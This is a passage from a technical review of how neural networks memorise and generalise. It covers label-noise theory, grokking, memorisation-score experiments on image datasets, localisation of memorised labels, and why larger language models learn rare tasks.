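Their first theorem is that error in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction. Let g be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the training outputs, and J the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction −Jᵀg. A pattern belongs to the reservoir if its contribution to Jᵀg stays at zero throughout training. Such a pattern never moves the weights, so it cannot change any test prediction.

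Litman and Guo then explain benign overfitting as label noise that sits in the reservoir when the network fits every label. This conflicts with their own definitions. The reservoir holds error that training has not removed, and a network that fits every label has no error left. Their formula for this case agrees. With fixed features and label noise of variance s², fitting all the labels adds

s² Σⱼ |J_test vⱼ|²/σⱼ²

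to the squared error summed over the test examples. Here σⱼ measures how strongly the training examples cover the direction vⱼ in weight space, and |J_test vⱼ| measures how strongly the test examples do. This is the amplification of label noise known from linear regression. It is small only under special conditions on the data, and in Litman and Guo's own experiment with labels of pure noise, test error rose in proportion to it.

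Under stochastic gradient descent with step size η and batches of b examples, a real signal in the signal channel changes test predictions in proportion to the training time T. A noise pattern there changes test predictions by at most on the order of T/√n + √(ηT/b), where n is the number of training examples, provided that replacing a few of those examples has little effect on the relevant gradients. With 10,000 examples, T/√n is 100 times smaller than the signal's contribution, ignoring constants, though both grow with T.

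For squared loss, Litman and Guo also proved that the change in the test outputs is an exact linear function of the change in the training outputs, even if the features change substantially. In an experiment where the matrix JJᵀ changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, the test changes computed with this function had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes. Computing the function requires the test inputs and the complete training run, so it can only describe the changes after training.

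The theory also leads to a practical rule: update a weight only if

(average gradient)² > (variance of the gradient across the batch)/(b − 1).

This rule favours changes shared by many examples, much as a shared signal adds up while private noise cancels. A small transformer trained with the rule on a quarter of the table for division modulo 97 reached 95% test accuracy after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 steps with AdamW, a standard optimiser. Litman and Guo fine-tuned a small language model on preferences between pairs of answers, with 30% of the preferences reversed. The rule raised accuracy on correct preferences from 56.6% to 64.1%.

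In its strict form, the rule never updates a weight that only one example in the batch would change, because the two sides of the inequality are then equal. This suppresses memorisation of wrong labels, but by Feldman's argument it should also hurt accuracy on long-tailed data, where memorising a label seen only once often helps.

### What the follow-up corrects

Litman and Guo also use their theory to explain *grokking*, in which test accuracy rises long after a network has fitted its training labels. They attribute the delay to signal moving from the reservoir into the signal channel as the features change. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) develops this idea and limits it in several ways.

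The exact reservoir is empty if, for any stretch of training, every pattern of training error moves the weights at least a little. Amir therefore also considers an *effective* reservoir of patterns that training reduces only slightly, and proves that their influence on test predictions is correspondingly small. A pattern's influence is the product of how much training reduces it and how efficiently the resulting weight change carries over to test inputs. This influence does not always improve test predictions, since it can move them in the wrong direction or too far.

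Amir also shows that long delays do not require changing features. In the simplest example, the training error has a fast component and a slow one:

training loss = ½(a²e^(−2κ₁t) + b²e^(−2κ₂t)).

The test error depends only on the slow component. With a = 1, b = 0.1, κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 0.001, the training loss falls from 0.505 to below 0.01 by time 2.3, while the test loss takes until about time 2,300 to fall by 99%. When the delay begins, the slow component still contributes to the training loss, so the network has not fitted its training data exactly, but the contribution is too small to notice.

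A classification version with the same rates also produces a jump, with test accuracy going from zero to 100% almost instantly at about time 693. All test examples start on the wrong side of the decision boundary and cross it when the slow component is half learned, but the outputs change smoothly throughout. A sudden rise in accuracy is therefore not evidence of a sudden change inside the network.

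Amir also proves that one generally cannot tell from the training run alone whether or when a network will generalise. The same run can succeed on one distribution of test inputs and fail on another, so any prediction needs some information about how the test inputs relate to the training data.

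## Measurements of memorisation in trained networks

Feldman and Zhang measured how much individual training photographs help a network classify individual test photographs. They wanted to test Feldman's long-tail theorem, which implies that networks memorise rare examples because each one helps them classify new members of its subpopulation.

### A score for every image

Feldman's memorisation score compares networks trained with and without a given example. Measuring it directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each image is then missing from about 30% of the training sets, so the same networks can be used to estimate every image's score.

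The *influence* of a training image on a test image is the difference in accuracy on the test image between networks trained with the training image and networks trained without it. The experiments used 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet.

On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored 0.3 or more. High scores were much rarer on MNIST, where digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. This fits Feldman's model, in which a dataset made up of a few large subpopulations has few singletons.

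But high scores alone are weak evidence for the theorem. The average score equals the generalisation gap, so any network that fits its training set but misclassifies a quarter of test images must have an average of about 0.25. The theorem's more distinctive prediction is that the stored labels are useful.

### Training without the memorised images

When Feldman and Zhang removed the most memorised 32% of ImageNet training images, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than the average image, even though some were outliers or mislabelled.

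The long-tail theorem gives only one possible reason why unusual images are valuable. They may also help a network place the boundary between two common kinds of object, even if the data contain no rare subpopulations.

Class imbalance could also contribute. *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a related score and found that some ImageNet classes, such as "projectile", are far more varied than others, such as "yellow lady's slipper". Removing the highest-scoring images probably takes a larger share from the varied classes, while random removal takes about the same share from each class.

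The result also depends on the threshold. A high threshold selects a small group with many outliers, while a lower one also includes images that the network could almost have labelled correctly without memorising them.

### Training images and the test images they help

The theorem makes a more specific prediction that avoids some of these problems. If a memorised image is the only one from its subpopulation in the training set, it should greatly improve accuracy on a few similar test images and do little for the rest. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

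| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images paired with only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The two images look alike in most pairs, and nearly 90% of the test images appear in only one pair, as the theorem predicts for singletons.

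Feldman and Zhang then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images from these pairs, at most 2% of the training set. Average test accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 paired test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 points of the 2.54-point overall drop. Class imbalance can't easily explain a loss so concentrated on the test images paired with the removed ones.

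Near-duplicates are a more serious problem. CIFAR-100 contains many of them, and pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-identical pictures or photographs from the same series. These pairs show that memorising a training image helps when a test image is almost a copy of it, but that may reflect how people collected the dataset rather than a natural long tail. More than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of these were similar pictures from different sources. But the near-duplicates account for a larger share of the accuracy gain than of the pairs, because the training image in each one raises accuracy on the test image by more than 40 percentage points.

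The threshold of 0.15 is a compromise. A lower threshold would have let in more pairs by chance, but 0.15 misses test images that several training images each help a little, so it favours test images with a single training partner. Two separate sets of 2,000 networks gave 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs from each set also appeared in the other.

Most memorised images had no partner. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that networks tend to memorise every example from the tail, but only some of these noticeably affect any test example. This is partly because test sets are small. A subpopulation with a frequency of 1/50,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among 10,000 test images. If all 18,099 memorised images in CIFAR-100 came from such subpopulations, about 3,300 would have a partner, but at most 1,015 did. The memorised images without partners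 probably include many outliers, mislabelled images and members of still rarer subpopulations.

The removal experiments also do not quite test the theorem, which compares a learner that fits a rare example with one that is given the example but does not fit it. Removing the image also removes any useful features the network could have learned from it. Studies that suppress memorisation while keeping every image, such as the work on private training by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, are closer to this comparison, although they change the training method as well.

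### Wrong labels and rare cases in the same ranking

Jiang and colleagues asked how much data a network needs before it can correctly label an example it has not seen. Their *consistency score* is the probability that a network labels an example correctly after training on a random subset of the data that excludes that example, averaged over subset sizes from 10% to 90% of the data. They trained 2,000 networks for each subset size. For a single subset size, the score is roughly one minus the memorisation score, because networks label nearly all their own training examples correctly.

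Mislabelled images and rare but valid ones both ranked near the bottom. The lowest-ranked images included a burning forest and a fallen bottle, along with ambiguous and apparently mislabelled images. Even when trained on 90% of the data, networks sometimes classified such images correctly less often than chance. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who learn the regular past tense and start saying "goed".

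On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, removing the lowest-ranked training images at first improved test accuracy, but accuracy fell once about 10,000 had been removed. Jiang and colleagues explain that mislabelled images mostly rank lowest, followed by rare but correctly labelled ones. This supports Feldman's view that memorised examples are a mixture of useful and useless ones, and it shows how much the result of a removal experiment can depend on how many images are removed. It also suggests that the two kinds can be partly distinguished, at least by training thousands of networks. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing low-ranked images was no better than removing random ones.

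Experiments that assign labels at random probably make mislabelled images look easier to separate from correctly labelled ones than they are. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to a quarter of CIFAR-10 and could identify over 95% of these images from how slowly a network learned them. But people tend to mislabel images that are confusing, and *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks memorise such human errors more easily than artificial ones. A method that finds random errors may therefore do worse on human errors.

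A network's average confidence in an example's label during training, a measure of how quickly it learns the example, had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the consistency score. This agrees with the patch models' prediction that networks learn a feature sooner when many examples share it. Distances between raw pixels had correlations of at most about 0.15 with the score. Whether a photograph is atypical for a network therefore seems to depend on the features the network has learned, as Feldman had suggested. Most of the data models instead define rarity in the input itself.

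### Reviews with mixed opinions

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three language tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. They used one network's gradients to estimate how much its confidence in an example's label would fall if training gave that example slightly less weight, instead of training thousands of networks.

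In the film reviews, the most memorised sentences mixed positive and negative phrases. On average, 23% of the phrases in a negative review were positive, compared with 36% in the most memorised tenth and 15% in the least memorised tenth. The parts that most needed memorising were often those that suggested the wrong label, such as praise in a negative review.

Removing the 30% of reviews with the highest memorisation scores lowered test accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 points for random removal. Removing the highest-scoring examples also lowered accuracy more than random removal on the other two tasks. The difference for reviews is only about 13 of 1,821 test sentences, and the score's formula assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which deep networks don't have. Mixed reviews may also be difficult without being rare, so the result is better evidence that memorised examples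 are useful than that small subpopulations exist.

*Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) turned such reviews into a data model. Positive examples cluster at μ. Most negative examples cluster at −μ, but a few cluster at 3μ, on the far side of the positive examples. No straight boundary can separate the classes, so if a tenth of the negative examples are in the far cluster, a linear classifier gets at least about 5% of all examples wrong, however far apart the clusters are. A classifier that fits three clusters can make almost no errors. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the gap between linear and non-linear classifiers narrowed as the tail became shorter. But the far cluster can contain many training examples, and a flexible classifier can then learn it without memorising any label in Feldman's sense.

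### Which layers hold the stored labels?

The two-layer data models make no prediction about depth. Feldman and Zhang found evidence against the conclusion of several earlier studies that the first layers of an image classifier learn general features and the last ones memorise. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything but its last layer, and retrained that layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was trained on random subsets. The frozen layers had already placed the unusual images close to others of their class.

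Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave 10% of training images wrong labels and examined where networks stored those labels. They reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, keeping the other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held the information needed to do this.

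Next, they took one image at a time and switched off the units most important to it until the prediction changed. In convolutional layers, a unit means a whole channel. Changing the prediction took 5.1 units on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one, and the units were scattered over many layers. Removing the units that mattered for a mislabelled image also did less damage to other predictions than removing those that mattered for a correctly labelled one. This fits the idea of private tags, but smaller margins for mislabelled images could produce a similar difference. In the example with two noisy clusters, mislabelled points had smaller margins than correctly labelled ones even though a single weight vector stored everything the model had learned.

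Maini, Mozer and colleagues then tried to control where a network memorises. During training, some units were always active, and each image also had a small set of extra units that were active only when the network was training on that image. The researchers switched off all the extra units for testing. The table gives accuracies in per cent before and after they did so.

| Dataset | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
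|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 99.2 | 100 → 0.1 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.9 → 95.8 | 99.6 → 1.4 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

Most of the supposedly correctly labelled images that the network lost were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled. According to Feldman, losing the rare valid ones should reduce test accuracy, but here the benefit of discarding thousands of wrong labels outweighed any such reduction.

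Memorisation of rare valid images was harder to trace to particular layers. When the researchers used images with low consistency scores instead of mislabelled images, they could retrain any single layer without them and the network still classified them all correctly. A network may partly recognise such images from features they share with others, which would not help it reproduce a random wrong label.

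### Are the two kinds of gradient at right angles?

In the same experiments, only 10% of the labels were wrong, but the mislabelled images together contributed about as much to the gradient as all the others. For most of the time that the network was learning the wrong labels, the gradients from the two groups had a cosine similarity below −0.75 in every layer, so they largely cancelled. Maini, Mozer and colleagues conclude that overfitting to wrong labels may not be benign in practice.

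In the example of two noisy clusters with 100 examples, 10,000 dimensions and 5 wrong labels, the corresponding cosine is about −0.05, because private noise dominates both gradients. With 50,000 examples and 10% wrong labels, the same formula gives −0.96, because the noise averages out and the shared signal remains. The data model can therefore produce strongly opposed gradients, but they suggest that training on CIFAR-10 resembles a case with more examples than dimensions, which most of the theorems exclude.

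### Localisation in language models

In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) changed 15% of the labels in 12 language classification tasks. For two tasks they examined closely, they had to alter seven to ten of a model's 12 layers to undo the memorisation completely. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, but later layers became more important on tasks where the models generalised better. They warn that a changed label may not behave like a naturally difficult example, such as a sarcastic review.

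Studies of text that models can recite word for word also disagree about which layers are responsible. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts two studies that point to the early layers with one that reduced recitation by switching off attention in the last layers. For image generators, *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that a single unit can be responsible for several memorised images, while the most strongly memorised images depend on many units across several layers.

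Whether a model stores a text separately may depend on how unusual the text is. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 stories that appeared 128 times each. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. Switching off selected units removed the random strings with little harm to the model, but removing ordinary repeated stories was harder and did more damage. The random strings behave like input noise and have little in common with other text. An ordinary story shares words and grammar with the rest of the data, so a model can reuse general features to store it.

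Ghosal and colleagues also scaled the method of assigning extra units up to models with 1.7 billion parameters. Each repeated text had its own set of units. Switching these units off closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and new text, while performance on new text matched that of an ordinarily trained model. Repeated text can therefore contribute to general ability even when much of its exact wording is stored in separate units.

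### Shared and private directions in the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for memorisation in directions of weight space instead of individual units. They measured *curvature*, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A memorised example creates high curvature in some directions, but these differ from example to example, so their curvature is low when averaged over a large dataset. Directions that many examples use keep a high average curvature. Similarly, in the data models, contributions from different examples add up along the shared signal direction, but their private noise does not add up in this way.

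The researchers removed the low-curvature parts of selected layers in an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. The network then gave 3.5% of the mislabelled training images their wrong labels, down from 81.6%, and 66.5% their true labels, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. This strongly supports the idea that a network can learn a general rule and store exceptions to it in largely separate directions.

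The separation was less clean in OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion parameters. The edit reduced exact recitation of memorised training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%, but it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, 74% to 86% on questions that required recalling facts, and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. Accuracy changed little for facts about common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by as much as 78% for the rarest relations, such as a company's chief executive.

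One would expect this if rare facts use directions that few other examples need, and it means that removing private directions removes useful knowledge along with recited text. But Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by how an earlier model represented them, which only roughly reflects how often each appears. The model may have lost arithmetic because it had memorised individual sums, or because it uses specialised directions for precise calculation. In one example the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but got the final addition wrong.

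### Rare tasks in models of different sizes

All these experiments examine examples that a network has already fitted. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, asked why small models fail to learn some rare tasks at all. They began with a mixture of regression tasks, each with its own set of features. Task k appears with frequency πₖ, and its j-th feature has strength λₖⱼ. A model with N hidden units can represent N features, and they proved that the lowest total loss comes from keeping those with the largest

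utility = πₖλₖⱼ.

One of their settings has 32 tasks. The frequency of task k is proportional to 1/k, and the strength of the j-th feature of every task is proportional to 1/j². With these frequencies and strengths, 43 features of other tasks have a higher utility than the main feature of the rarest task. The best model with 43 units therefore has five features for the most common task and none for the rarest. Training for ten times as long did not help the small models in their simulations.

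Larger models learn the rare tasks because gradients from the common tasks interfere less with them. Common tasks change the weights only while the model still makes errors on them. Once a wide model has learned the main features of the common tasks, their gradients shrink, and the model retains what it learns from a rare example until the next one arrives. In a narrow model, the common tasks keep producing large gradients, which overwrite the rare task's features. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying the missed examples all at once, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Between these batches, narrow models lost most of what they had learned about the rare task, while wide models kept it and built on it.

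They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition, written in 100 arbitrary tokens. The frequency of these examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they could also do them on pairs of tokens held out from training. Longer gaps between examples again raised the loss, even when the total number of examples was the same.

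The researchers measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the comparison task. In the 20-million-parameter model it was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.09 between batches. In the one-billion-parameter model it was almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Some of this difference may be simple geometry, as with the noise vectors in the data models, because the larger model's gradients have more coordinates.

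### How this differs from the data models' account

In the patch models, fading gradients stop a network from learning rare features. In the OLMo study, they protect rare tasks, because the gradients that fade are those of the common tasks. The two accounts are compatible but describe different conditions. The patch models reuse a fixed set of noisy images, so storing noise can remove the training error, whereas the synthetic regression tasks have an unlimited supply of examples and no noise to store.

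The two models also differ in the role of network size. In the model of Shen and colleagues, whether a network learns a rare feature depends on how many training images show it and how strong the noise is. In the regression mixture, it also depends on how many units remain after the network has learned the common features. The closest parallel among the earlier models is the small autoencoder, which represented only five of 10,000 features.

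Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that their results agree with Feldman, because keeping traces of rare examples helps a model find the rule behind them. But they tested models on new pairs of tokens whose answers follow from a rule, whereas Feldman's theorem concerns labels that cannot be inferred from other examples. Their evidence therefore supports competition for capacity more directly than it supports the need to memorise singletons.

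Frequency and repetition also changed together in the OLMo experiments. Each task had about 5,000 training examples. Over 50,000 steps, each example appears about once at the lowest frequency and about 10,000 times at the highest. A failure at low frequency could therefore come from too little training on the task as well as from interference. The experiment with different gaps is better evidence for interference because it kept the number of examples fixed. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues accept that larger models may also learn more from each example, and present interference as one of several reasons why size helps.
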